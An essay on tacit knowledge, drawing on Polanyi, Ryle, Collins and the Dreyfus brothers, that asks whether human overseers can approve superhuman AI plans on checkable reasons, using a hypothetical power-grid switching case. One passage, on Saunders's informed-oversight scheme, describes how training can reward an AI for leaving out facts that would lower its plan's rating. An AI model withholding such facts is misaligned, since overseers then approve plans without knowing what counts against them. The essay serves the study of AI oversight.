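# Tacit knowledge and the limits of explaining AI plans

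## What it means to approve a plan because its reasons check out

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. A standard example in philosophy is the chicken-sexer, a hatchery worker who can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say what distinguishes them. Such cases matter for AI safety because an AI system that outperforms every human at some task might hold much of its skill in this form. One common idea for controlling a powerful system is to let it carry out a plan only when it can give reasons that people can check. If nobody can turn the skill behind the best plans into reasons, people must either block those plans or approve them without reasons they can check.

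In explanation-based approval, a system proposes a plan and gives reasons for it, and an overseer (one person, a committee, or a group with software and other AI systems to help it) tries to follow the reasons and check them. The overseer approves the plan if the reasons hold up, and refuses it if they fail or the overseer cannot follow them. This decision comes before anyone has seen a result. The reasons have to come in checkable steps, meaning steps that the overseer can judge right or wrong with the knowledge, tools and time available. For example, an engineer with a grid simulator can check the claim "This line will carry 552 megawatts", but a judge with only an afternoon probably cannot.

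People can be involved at other points besides approving a plan in advance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists setting the goal, confirming a single transaction, watching the system at work, stepping in midway, inspecting the finished product and investigating an accident. One reason to involve a person early is that some actions are irreversible. If an agent asks only after taking such an action, the person is being notified and can no longer prevent it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), AI systems also make errors at rates and in patterns that checking outputs afterwards does not reliably catch. *MONA* (2025) builds early judgement into training by including in the reward the overseer's estimate of how far an action improves future prospects.

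*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of each action as impossible when agents take long series of actions, and reserves human decisions for set points that depend on risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) examines a different arrangement, in which people set rules, limits and conditions for escalation beforehand and the agent plans freely within them. Both arrangements leave explanation-based approval for a small number of large decisions. Even then, the approval covers only what the plan says, so someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out.

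### A healthy line and a storm

In a hypothetical case, an AI system runs a regional power grid while control-room operators supervise it. Six hours before a storm, it advises them to disconnect the Ridge line, a high-voltage line with no faults.

The advice sounds wrong because operators normally keep every transmission line in service, so that power has other paths when one fails. They also remember the blackout that hit the American Southwest on 8 September 2011, which began when a technician in Arizona mistakenly switched a 500-kilovolt line.

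Yet the advice could be sound. Adding a road to a network can slow down all the traffic on it, an effect known as Braess's paradox. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes the same effect in power networks, where removing particular lines can improve overall performance. *Reducing the Risk of Cascading Failures via Transmission Switching* (Sadat and Sahraei-Ardakani, 2018) applied the idea to cascades, in which one line trips, its power shifts onto neighbouring lines, and one of those overloads and trips too. In simulations on a standard test network, switching out chosen lines made the grid less susceptible to cascades, whether operators did it before or after the first failure.

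The physics comes down to one number for each pair of lines, the line outage distribution factor. A factor of 0.5 means that half the power on line *j* lands on line *i* if *j* goes out:

new flow on *i* ≈ old flow on *i* + factor × old flow on *j*

Suppose the Valley line carries 500 megawatts and can take 600, while the Coast line carries 400. With a factor of 0.5, losing the Coast line would push the Valley line to 500 + 0.5 × 400 = 700 megawatts. Its protection would then disconnect it, which could start a cascade. Suppose the operators instead open the Ridge line first. It carries 300 megawatts and its factor on the Valley line is −0.4, so the load on the Valley line drops to 500 − 0.4 × 300 = 380 megawatts. The load on the Coast line rises to 430. Opening the Ridge line also changes the factors, so the operators must recompute them. If the factor between Coast and Valley is now 0.4,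 losing the Coast line would bring the Valley line to 380 + 0.4 × 430 = 552 megawatts, below its 600-megawatt limit.

An operator can check all of that with ordinary control-room software. The formula is an approximation that treats the grid as linear and leaves out voltage problems and fast dynamics. Sadat and Sahraei-Ardakani defend it by arguing that cascades always begin with the kind of overload it captures, so an overseer who doubts this has a specific assumption to challenge.

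But the sums show only that, if the storm takes out the Coast line, the grid does better with the Ridge line open. If the storm brings down some other line, the region may badly need the spare path it gave up. So the plan also needs a forecast that the Coast line is the one in danger, and that forecast comes from a neural network trained on several thousand past storms. When the operators ask why the Coast line is in danger, the system can give little explanation beyond the fact that storms like this one have tended to break lines like that one. The forecast is a learnt judgement that rests on generalising from many examples, not on a chain of inferences.

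Real outage forecasters have far less to go on. The deep-learning model in *From Forecast to Action* (2025) predicts outages hour by hour during tropical cyclones, in squares four kilometres across. Its training data covered four cyclones, and its developers tested it by holding out one storm at a time. *Operational early warning of thunderstorm-driven power outages from open data* (2025) traces the field from generalized linear models through decision-tree methods to deep networks. A person can read off the weight of each factor in a generalized linear model, but those models were not very accurate about where outages would fall. Forecasters have been replacing readable models with ones that capture more complicated patterns, which makes the invented case less far-fetched than it may look.

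### Four things the operators might be asking for

When the operators ask "why?", they may want an articulation of how the system reached its judgement, an explanation of why the plan should work, verification that it will work, or an understanding of the whole matter. People often confuse these, but a plan can have any of them without the others.

Philosophers of science have long separated how someone reached an idea from what supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* calls these the "context of discovery", where a new idea comes from, and the "context of justification", where people defend and test it. William Whewell, writing in 1840, thought that every discovery starts with a "happy thought" whose origin nobody can trace, but he still required the discoverer to develop and verify it. Likewise, the power-flow calculations support the choice of the Ridge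 line even if no one can reconstruct how the system reached it. Conversely, a system might accurately report that it chose the line because similar switching had preceded good outcomes in training, but that reason would only weakly support the choice.

The gap between the two matters for rationalisation, a plausible reason produced after a judgement that did not cause the judgement. An overseer need not always reject a rationalisation. If every step of the reason checks out and the steps together support the plan, it doesn't matter who thought of them or when. Rationalisation becomes dangerous when the overseer cannot check some step and has to trust the system, or when the reason leaves out something that would count against the plan. Training can encourage such omissions. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a scheme in which an agent produces an action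 and an explanation, and its score is the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. This can reward omissions when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the system has detected signs that the Ridge line may be hard to reconnect. Mentioning them would raise its score for informativeness but might lower the plan's rating by more.

People can verify a prediction without being able to explain it. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, where people train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead. Anyone can verify the predictions by looking at the sky, though nobody can explain why the planets move as they do. The storm forecast is a harder case, because an overseer can fully verify tonight's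 forecast only by seeing tonight's storm. A good record on earlier storms is evidence about the forecaster, and an overseer might reasonably act on it, but the approval would then rest on the track record rather than on reasons the overseer had checked.

Understanding is a state of the overseer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard: someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows why they rise and fall, but would keep asking questions because she does not yet grasp how gravity produces them. On one influential account, the missing part is the ability to draw new inferences. An operator who had only confirmed each sum in the Ridge plan might have no idea what to do if the Coast line were carrying half as much, while one who understood the plan could say.

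Feeling that you understand a plan's reasons is a poor guide to whether they are sound. People are often satisfied by bad explanations and can be unsatisfied by accurate ones. Psychologists have found that people commonly think they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they don't. An overseer who approves a plan because the explanation made sense has not checked whether the explanation is correct.

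Explanation-based approval requires the second of these four things, an explanation of why the plan should work, in steps the overseer can check. It does not require an accurate account of the system's thinking, and the overseer has to decide before the plan is fully verified. The overseer needs some understanding to follow the reasons, but much less than it would take to come up with the plan.

### Four meanings of "cannot be explained"

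Someone who calls a plan unexplainable may mean any of the following.

1. No explanation exists. Nothing supports the plan except the fact that it would work.
2. Explanations exist, but none is short enough for anyone to get through.
3. A short enough explanation exists, but the system cannot find it.
4. The system can give one, but this overseer cannot check it in the time available.

Only the case where no explanation exists is plainly a limit in principle, because no amount of effort could find one. Clear examples of this are also hard to find. Storms break power lines through wind, falling trees and corroded fittings, so every failure has some causal explanation, even when nobody knows it.

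Excessive length is a more awkward case. Once the vocabulary is fixed, the plan determines the length of its shortest explanation. Whether that is too long depends on how much time is available. A comparison with three thousand past storms is not feasible in six hours, but it is in a year-long inquiry. Excessive length is therefore a limit of degree, even though the minimum length is fixed.

An explanation that the system has failed to find is a matter of degree too, because more searching might turn it up. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, modelled one way for the search to fail. The explainer holds *N* concepts, of which the listener already shares *K*. To get a new idea across, the explainer must hit on a shared concept and build a path from there. Neither side knows which concepts they share, so the explainer tries them one at a time, and each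 try costs both sides something. In the simplest version, where every concept connects to every other, the expected number of tries is

*N* / (*K* + 1)

With 300 concepts, finding a shared one takes about 27 tries on average if 10 are shared, and about 100 if only 2 are. Each failure also makes success on the next try look less likely. If the two sides start with no idea how much they share, and so treat every amount as equally likely, a single miss lowers the chance they give the next try from a half to about a third. (Sides that begin with a confident estimate hold out longer.) Eventually another try is no longer worth the effort, and a rational pair gives up even though a shared concept exists.

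Truong and colleagues' model doesn't support their conclusion that this is a fundamental constraint and that trust in AI may be permanently necessary. The explainer has a finite list of concepts, so if the two sides share any, a long enough search will find one. The search ends early only because it takes time and effort. They also find that more knowledgeable explainers have less to gain from starting, but this assumes that the overlap stays fixed as the explainer's knowledge grows. A system that learnt from human writing presumably shares more with its listeners as it learns more. The result is still useful because it shows that explanation can fail even when both parties are honest, communication is perfect and no knowledge is tacit. A system's failure to explain a plan is therefore not enough to suggest that its knowledge is tacit.

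When the obstacle is checking the reasons in time, the limit depends on who the overseer is. A mayor could not check the power-flow calculations before the storm, but a grid engineer could do it in minutes. A team of engineers with a second AI system might also be able to test the storm forecast, for instance by changing the wind speed and seeing whether the prediction changes as it should. The plan and the reasons are the same in each case, so a claim that a plan is unexplainable in this sense is incomplete unless it specifies the overseer.

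### The argument to test

The worry about tacit skill and oversight comes down to a short argument.

1. The highest skill is tacit: those who have it, human or machine, cannot fully say what they know.
2. Nobody can put tacit skill into checkable steps.
3. So no overseer can approve the best superhuman plans on their reasons.

Premise 1 draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's thesis that people know more than they can tell. Extending this thesis to machines needs separate evidence.

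Premise 2 is ambiguous because "cannot be explained" has two readings. If it means that no explanation exists, the conclusion holds permanently. If it means that the present overseer would run out of time, the conclusion is only that we should find a better-equipped overseer or start earlier. Someone could easily cite the plentiful evidence for the second, weaker reading and then draw the permanent conclusion, which only the first, stronger reading supports.

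The step from 2 to 3 is also flawed, because it assumes that the only reasons for a plan are the ones that produced it. That is false for the physics of the Ridge plan, since the operators can do the calculations whatever first led the system to choose that line. It is much closer to true for the storm forecast, where the learnt judgement is one of the reasons, and without it there is no case for opening the Ridge line tonight. If the argument works anywhere, it works for plans like this, which depend partly on a judgement that nobody can explain.

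The conclusion also covers only the *best* plans. An overseer who insists on checkable reasons will still have other plans to approve, and the argument doesn't establish how much worse they are. For example, the operators could leave the Ridge line alone and relieve the grid by shifting output between power stations. This is slower and usually more expensive than opening a circuit breaker, and Sadat and Sahraei-Ardakani note that operators have often used up this option by the time a grid is under stress.

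## Polanyi's account of why we know more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) was a physical chemist who became a philosopher. According to Smith (2003) in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he was born in Budapest, worked on crystals and reaction rates in Berlin, and emigrated to Britain when Hitler came to power. In 1948, Smith writes, he gave up a chair in physical chemistry at Manchester for one in social sciences. He had come to believe that no set of rules accounts for how a scientist finds a good idea. He set out his own account in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by writing that "we can know more than we can tell".

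That remark covers two claims. The first is that skilled people rely on particulars they do not specify. The second is that following a stated rule takes skill that the rule leaves out, which would be true even if an expert's account had no gaps.

### Attending from the clues

Polanyi's explanation starts with attention. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) asks the reader to look at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and move the finger back and forth. The finger seems to swell as it comes closer, which it does not usually do. The paper hides the edges of the visual field, so those edges must normally help keep the finger's apparent size steady, even though the viewer pays them no attention.

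Polanyi calls our awareness of such clues subsidiary and our awareness of the finger focal. We attend *from* the clues *to* the whole they make up, and tacit knowing is the act of joining them. We could look directly at some of the clues, such as the things at the edge of vision, but we cannot experience others, such as the contraction of the eye muscles, by themselves.

Most people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but cannot say how. On Polanyi's account, they attend from features such as the nose and hairline to the face as a whole. He argued that a witness still relies on knowledge she cannot put into words when she conveys a face by choosing features from the police Identikit's stock of drawings. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tacit knowledge and AI-generated science, recounts his argument that she has to match each drawn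 feature against the face she remembers and cannot say how she does it.

A cyclist may likewise have no idea how she stays upright, or a wrong idea, and ride perfectly well. The physics is not mysterious. A rider who starts to tip steers towards the side she is tipping to, and for a small lean the curve that holds her up has a radius of roughly

radius ≈ speed² / (*g* × angle of lean)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and the angle is in radians. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the radius is 25 / (9.8 × 0.1), or about 26 metres. Doubling the speed makes it about 102 metres. Polanyi gives the same proportion and points out that nobody learns to ride by taking it to heart.

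Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not say which syllables came before shocks. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for several years before accepting it.

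### What happens when attention turns to the clues

Polanyi says a pianist can paralyse himself by concentrating on his fingers. Anyone can produce a milder version of this effect by repeating a word and listening to its sound until the word loses its meaning. Focusing on a clue prevents us from using it to attend to the thing it belongs to.

Later experiments give Polanyi's account some support. Chuma and colleagues cite work showing that witnesses became worse at picking a face out of a line-up after describing it in words, though a replication across many laboratories found a smaller effect. They also cite a study of practised golfers whose putting broke down under pressure, as one would expect if they had started to monitor each step of the stroke.

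But attending to the particulars disrupts a performance only while it is under way. The pianist can describe his fingering after the concert, and a camera can record it during the concert without disturbing him. Polanyi acknowledged this in a 1962 essay, reproduced by *The Competitiveness of Nations*, where he wrote that we can make knowing less tacit by switching our attention to the particulars, and that explicit inference then takes over to that extent. The philosopher Esther Meek (2013), reviewing a book called *Tacit Knowledge*, defends him similarly, arguing that we cannot articulate a clue while we are relying on it but may be able to at another time. An overseer who asks for reasons before a plan starts is asking at such a time.

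The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi described tacit knowledge as something that organisations can convert into explicit knowledge. Tsoukas called this a misreading of Polanyi and argued that tacit knowledge essentially can't be put into words. Chuma and colleagues think each side is right about some cases. They call knowledge contingently tacit if a new question would prompt someone to state it, and regime-bound if stating it requires conditions in which it no longer exists.

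Their exact example of the regime-bound kind is a computer memory that searches records of which scholars taught which. Stored addresses sometimes collide, so each step of a search has a confidence of about 0.997 instead of 1, and a path's score is the product of its steps. Ten steps give 0.997¹⁰, or about 0.97, and 56 steps give about 0.85, so the search ranks direct lines of descent higher. If an engineer repairs every collision to make each step exactly inspectable, every confidence becomes 1, all paths score 1, and the search no longer ranks direct lines higher.

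The arithmetic is right, but it is weak evidence that stating a skill destroys it. Anyone can say that the search favours short chains because small losses add up, and Chuma and colleagues agree that an outsider can state this law. They also report that people can reconstruct each ranking decision afterwards. Repairing the collisions destroys the preference for short chains without making it any harder to explain. Two of the four authors also work for Shuhari System, the company that sells hardware based on this memory.

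The philosopher Tim Thornton makes a more basic objection in *Tacit knowledge* (2020), that Polanyi never shows that *all* recognition works from clues to a whole. Recognising a colour, Thornton argues, does not seem to depend on noticing anything else. To keep his theory general, Polanyi would have to count traces in the brain as clues of which we have subsidiary awareness, which Thornton finds implausible. Nor does being unable to describe a clue mean that we are ignoring it. Someone might recognise her raincoat by looking straight at the way the sleeve meets the shoulder, even if she lacks the tailor's vocabulary to describe it. The first claim therefore holds for many skills, perhaps most, but it gives no general reason to think that we could never describe the missing particulars.

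### Why a stated rule still needs skill

The bicycle formula includes everything essential about balance, but it is still useless to a beginner. Polanyi makes the same point with a driving manual. Someone who has never seen a car could memorize the manual, but would still have to find the pedals and work out what each instruction means while pressing them. *Personal Knowledge*, in a passage quoted in *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), describes the rules of an art as maxims that guide only those who can integrate them into a practical knowledge of the art. Polanyi concludes from this that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, and that wholly explicit knowledge is "unthinkable".

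Lewis Carroll had published a purer version of the problem in 1895, in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". His example came from Euclid, but one from the grid works as well. Suppose an operator accepts two statements:

- A: If the Valley line carries less than 600 megawatts, its protection will not disconnect it.
- B: The Valley line will carry 552 megawatts.

She refuses to conclude that the protection will leave the line connected. A colleague says that she must conclude it if A and B are true. She writes that down as a further premise, C, and still refuses. Now she needs a premise D, that the conclusion follows if A, B and C are all true, and so on without end. More premises will not help her, because she lacks the ability to draw a conclusion from premises.

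The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this regress in "Knowing How and Knowing That" (1945) and developed the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He distinguished knowing a fact (knowing *that*) from being able to do something (knowing *how*). He argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a fact or rule and then applying it. People can consult rules well or badly, as when a chess player picks a maxim that doesn't suit the position. If consulting a rule well required first consulting another rule, nobody could ever begin. Some intelligent action must therefore happen without consulting rules first. Hubert Dreyfus later based his case against rule-following machines on a similar idea.

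Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a similar conclusion by considering how explanations can be misunderstood. Thornton quotes his story of a pupil who has learnt to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When told he has gone wrong, the pupil sincerely replies that he went on in the same way. His teacher can offer another explanation, but the pupil might take that one in an unexpected way too. The sociologist Harry Collins at first concluded that something unstated must fill a gap between every rule and its use. John McDowell, whom Thornton follows, denies that any gap exists for people trained in the practice, to whom a signpost simply points the way. On both views, words are not enough without training.

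Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's argument in a 2001 paper, "Knowing How". They replied that people use facts without consulting them. Someone who turns a doorknob uses her knowledge that turning it will open the door, without first considering that fact. The regress cannot start without that extra step. They also argued that knowing *how* is a kind of knowing *that*. On their view, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. A coach could know this about you before you could ride, so Stanley and Williamson added that you must grasp the way of riding practically and not just as an observer would. Critics reply that this requirement reintroduces the skill the theory was supposed to explain.

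Whoever is right, the dispute changes little for oversight. Even if the cyclist's knowledge is propositional, the cyclist knows a fact of the form "*this* is a way to ride". Such a fact can be hard to put into words, and a listener who cannot ride has no means of checking it.

### Why laboratories could not copy a laser from paper

Collins's best-known evidence came from his study of British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, which sends an electric discharge through carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian laboratory had announced a working design in 1970. Collins reported in "The TEA Set" (1974) that none of the British laboratories had succeeded using written sources alone. Advice from a go-between who had never built a working laser did not help either. The successful builders had spent time with people who already had one running.

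This is weaker support than it looks for the view that scientists cannot write down what they know, because one thing the builders missed was that a particular electrical lead had to be short. Those who copied the layout of a working laser got this right without knowing that it mattered, and once somebody noticed it, one sentence was enough to pass it on. Collins later concluded that his early work had mixed three kinds of tacit knowledge, which he separated in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He defends the division in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), where he says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational tacit knowledge.

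| Kind | Why people leave it unsaid | What could bring it out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | They are keeping a secret, or do not realise what the learner needs to hear | Willingness, questions and time | The length of a lead in a laser |
| Somatic | Human bodies and brains have limits | Instruments, or a machine that does the task | Balancing on a bicycle |
| Collective | It depends on a society's judgements, which shift with context | Nothing that Collins could foresee | How uneven a good loaf may be |

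Somatic knowledge is tacit because of the bodies we happen to have. Collins gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly in the weaker gravity and a rider might have time to apply the balance formula as a rule. His example of collective knowledge is a master baker's. Engineers can mechanise much of the baking, but someone still has to judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal, and the people who eat bread set that standard. Collins claimed only that no series of small steps from present knowledge would make collective knowledge explicit, and he allowed that "some genius" might explain it tomorrow.

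Most of what goes unsaid may be relational. Stephen Henry, a physician writing in the same issue, filmed doctors and patients during routine visits, then interviewed them as they watched the recordings. Most of their comments were about things they hadn't noticed at the time. That is encouraging, although interviews can only collect what people can put into words.

Collins counts building a machine that does a job as a way of making the knowledge involved explicit. By that standard, a robot that rides a bicycle has made balancing explicit, even if its builders trained it by trial and error and cannot describe what it learnt. Thornton objects that Collins is now describing processes rather than knowledge, so that a sieve sorting stones could serve as a model of human skill. An overseer who approves AI plans based on explanations has a practical reason to side with Thornton, because she needs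 the knowledge articulated in words, rules or diagrams that she can check, and a second machine with the same skill does not provide that.

The same distinction matters for collective knowledge and language models. According to Chuma and colleagues, Collins and Thorne argued in 2026 that these models cannot yet access the judgements scientists use to decide which papers to take seriously, because those judgements form in conversation within small expert groups. If Collins and Thorne are wrong and a model has learned such judgements from text, it would have the knowledge as people do and be no better able than they are to state it.

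### Explaining by showing

In the book that Meek reviewed, Neil Gascoigne and Thornton argue that people can articulate tacit knowledge completely as long as they are allowed to point, as in "do this, here, now". A violin teacher who moves a pupil's elbow and says "like this" has conveyed something definite, and both of them can tell whether the pupil does it. But she cannot write it down in a form that would make sense to someone outside the room. On this view, tacit knowledge is practical and tied to context, but it has content that one person can show to another.

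Meek, a follower of Polanyi, objects that they take explicit knowledge as the ideal and then try to show that tacit knowledge measures up to it. But an overseer who approves plans based on explanations needs tacit knowledge to meet that standard. If demonstrating something counts as giving a reason for it, this kind of approval could cover many judgements that are hard to justify in writing. Whether it counts depends on whether the overseer can check a demonstration as a step in the explanation.

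Chick-sexing, despite its reputation, suggests that tacit knowledge can sometimes be put into words. Thornton points out that the theory is simple, because male and female chicks have different genitals, and that trainees often learnt from diagrams they later outgrew. The hard part is seeing the difference on a day-old chick held in the hand. After four to six weeks of training, a new sexer could sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95 per cent accuracy, and experts reached 98 per cent at more than a thousand an hour.

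A poultry farmer from Nagoya named Kojima had read about the theory and taught himself to tell male chicks from female ones. He began with 60-day-old chicks, then moved to 30-day-old chicks and progressively younger ones. Each stage prepared him to see a fainter version of what he had seen before, and anyone who doubted a verdict could wait for the chick to grow up. He could check the step "A male looks like this" because he could learn to see what it referred to and had another way to find out whether it was true.

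Without either of those, a demonstration shows much less. Suppose the grid system supports its storm forecast by showing forty past storms and the lines each one broke. The operators can confirm every record, but they can't confirm that tonight's storm is like those forty in the way that matters unless they can also see the likeness or test it separately. Wittgenstein's pupil had also seen plenty of correct examples. A demonstration leaves the viewer to work out how to go on to new cases, which is what is in doubt when a judgement is learnt.

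### A limit on every explanation

The claim that applying a stated rule takes unstated skill is as true of the power-flow calculation as of the storm forecast. An operator who checks the new load on the Valley line has to know which line on her screen that is, notice if a reading is out of date, and judge whether the linear approximation is good enough tonight. A manual could cover some of this, but she would still need skill to apply it. Even so, the calculation is about as easy to check as anything in a control room.

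Even computer-verified proofs depend on such skill. Chuma and colleagues describe AlphaProof Nexus, an AI system that writes mathematical proofs for a mechanical checker to test line by line. People had first translated the open problems into the checker's formal language. The checker could certify a proof of the translated statement, but experts who understood the mathematics had to judge whether that statement matched the original conjecture, and some translations did not.

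Chuma and colleagues worry more about what happens after a result is checked. In July 2026 mathematicians learnt that someone had used the AI model Fable to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed. A short calculation verifies the counterexample, but the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that, presented this way, it looks like a "massive miracle", and he wrote his own account to make sense of it. Chuma and colleagues call such results "rootless" because people can check them but nobody yet has the tacit grasp needed to teach or extend them. This is a real loss for mathematics, but a smaller one for an overseer who only has to decide whether the result is true.

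Polanyi's second claim therefore cannot support the argument that superhuman plans are beyond approval. Recipes, bridge designs and Euclid's proofs all rely on unstated skill, yet people check and accept them. The useful comparison is between the skill an explanation requires and the skill its overseer has. Grid operators can already read a power-flow calculation, but they cannot yet see what the forecaster has picked up from several thousand storms. Polanyi's argument leaves open whether they could learn to.

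## How experts come to act on recognition instead of rules

Most skilled people started out following rules that somebody taught them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, concluded that learners stop using those rules once they become experts. If they are right, experts don't reason their way to a decision, and any reasoning they give an overseer who asks for it is constructed afterward.

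The Dreyfus brothers' study began with a disagreement over how to train pilots. As Hubert Dreyfus later told it, an Air Force captain named Jack Thorpe disagreed with his superiors, who prepared pilots for emergencies by making them memorise rules. Thorpe consulted the psychologist Gary Klein, who told him to read Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which argued against the idea that a machine could become intelligent by following rules. The Air Force then offered to pay Dreyfus to study how people acquire skills. He knew nothing about skill acquisition or pilots, so he suggested involving his brother.

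### Five stages from novice to expert

Dreyfus and Dreyfus based *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980) mainly on people's descriptions of their own experience. They used an account of learning to improvise jazz, research on how weak and strong chess players see the board, and interviews with pilots. They distrusted laboratory experiments because they thought these remove the familiar context that skill depends on. The brothers later renamed and rearranged the stages, and the clearest version is in Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004).

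| Stage | What the learner notices | What makes some features stand out | How the learner chooses an action | A driver at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Features that anyone could recognise | Nothing yet | Applies a rule | Changes to second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Also things learnt from examples | Nothing yet | Applies a rule or a looser maxim | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
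| Competent | The same, in overwhelming number | A plan that the learner picks | Works it out | Leaving a motorway, decides that speed is what matters, then whether to brake |
| Proficient | The same | Experience | Works it out | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides what to do |
| Expert | The same, with finer distinctions | Experience | Sees what to do | Lifts off the accelerator without deciding to |

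The novice's gear rule fails on a hill, where following it stalls the car. Advanced beginners do better by listening to the engine, and they need examples to learn the sound because no list of features captures it. But as they learn to notice more, they have more to keep track of, and eventually this exhausts them. Competent drivers cope by picking a plan that limits what they have to pay attention to. Nobody can give them rules for picking it, because situations differ in more ways than anyone could list, so they have to take responsibility for the choice. The brothers think that taking responsibility makes further progress possible. A learner who is elated by a good result and sick at a bad one gradually comes to respond to each kind of situation directly. They cite Patricia Benner's research on nurses, in which trainees who stayed detached stopped improving.

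On this account, people learn by moving from abstract rules to particular cases, which reverses the usual view. The 1980 report supports it with an experiment on reasoning. Subjects had to say which of four cards they needed to turn over to test a rule, for example that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. (They need the vowel and the odd number.) Only seven of 24 people succeeded with arbitrary symbols, but 22 succeeded when the cards were envelopes and the rule was that sealed letters need a fivepenny stamp. Familiar material helped, but this may be because people apply a rule more reliably when they can see its point, in which case they are still using rules.

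The brothers also ran an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Although the sums occupied his analytical mind, he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Stuart Dreyfus doesn't give scores or compare this with Kaplan's play when he wasn't adding. The result suggests that a strong player can find good moves with very little analysis, which is a weaker claim than the one the brothers wanted to support.

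They went much further, writing that an expert normally does not solve problems or even think. The psychologist Fernand Gobet has cited their work as an example of the serious mistakes researchers make when they ignore other fields. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) replied that Gobet had read the work too selectively, and Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) still defend the claim for times when "things are proceeding normally".

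Dreyfus and Dreyfus make a more moderate version of the claim in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*. They say that the best experts do reflect before acting when there is time, but on whether they are seeing the situation in the right way rather than on the rules.

The same essay argues that if you ask an expert for his rules, you force him back to the level of a beginner, and he recites rules he learnt in school but no longer uses. Of the essay's arguments, this one matters most for explanation-based approval. The brothers were arguing against Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who thought that experts still use rules but can no longer remember them.

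Their example is a ballistics expert in court. After seeing thousands of bullets and the guns that fired them, he may have no doubt that a particular bullet came from a particular gun. A jury would dismiss him if he said only that, so he describes individual marks and connects them by principles, which he has no special skill at doing. Courts therefore end up favouring witnesses who argue well over those who match bullets well. An overseer who demands reasons might likewise favour AI systems that argue well over those that plan well.

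### What happened when engineers asked for the rules

Engineers came close to testing this in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs meant to do a specialist's job by applying the specialist's own rules. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known promoter of the idea, held that experts differ from beginners because they have built up a stock of rules of thumb. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the expert about cases, wrote down a tentative rule, ran the program on more cases, and went back to the expert when the results looked wrong.

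MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built to identify serious bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics, used several hundred rules of this kind. One ran roughly as follows. *If* the infection is in the blood and did not spread from elsewhere, *and* the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, *and* the bacteria probably entered through the gut, *then* there is evidence of strength 0.7 that they are *Bacteroides*. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, the program combined them:

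combined strength = *a* + *b* × (1 − *a*)

Strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 therefore gave 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

A doctor who wanted to know why MYCIN was asking a question could make it display the rule it was working on. But when William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he found that its explanations left out the reasons for the rules. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Doctors have this rule because the drug stains developing teeth, but the program contained nothing about teeth. Someone checking its reasoning could confirm that it had applied the rule correctly and still not know whether the rule was a good one.

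Collecting rules also proved slow, and Feigenbaum called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the field. When he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would agree, then add that anyone who saw enough cases would find that the rule wasn't true. At that point, Feigenbaum complained, knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

Feigenbaum believed that experts still follow rules without conscious attention, as people do when tying a shoelace. The Dreyfus brothers believed there was nothing to find except the special cases. Either view would explain why the interviews were frustrating. But the brothers' view also implies, testably, that a program built from experts' rules should beat beginners and never rival the experts.

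The medical program MYCIN is evidence against the claim that rule-based systems can't get past the level of a student. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test on ten cases of meningitis, in which eight specialists judged proposed treatments without knowing who had proposed them. MYCIN's treatments received an acceptability rating of 65 per cent, while those of five specialists on the medical faculty received between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent. The test was small, and doctors never used MYCIN routinely.

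Other systems did useful work for years. DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. XCON chose the parts for customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, which estimated that the system saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Both had the advantage that people could check the output without knowing how an expert would have reached it, since a proposed molecule has to fit the readings and a proposed set of parts has to fit together.

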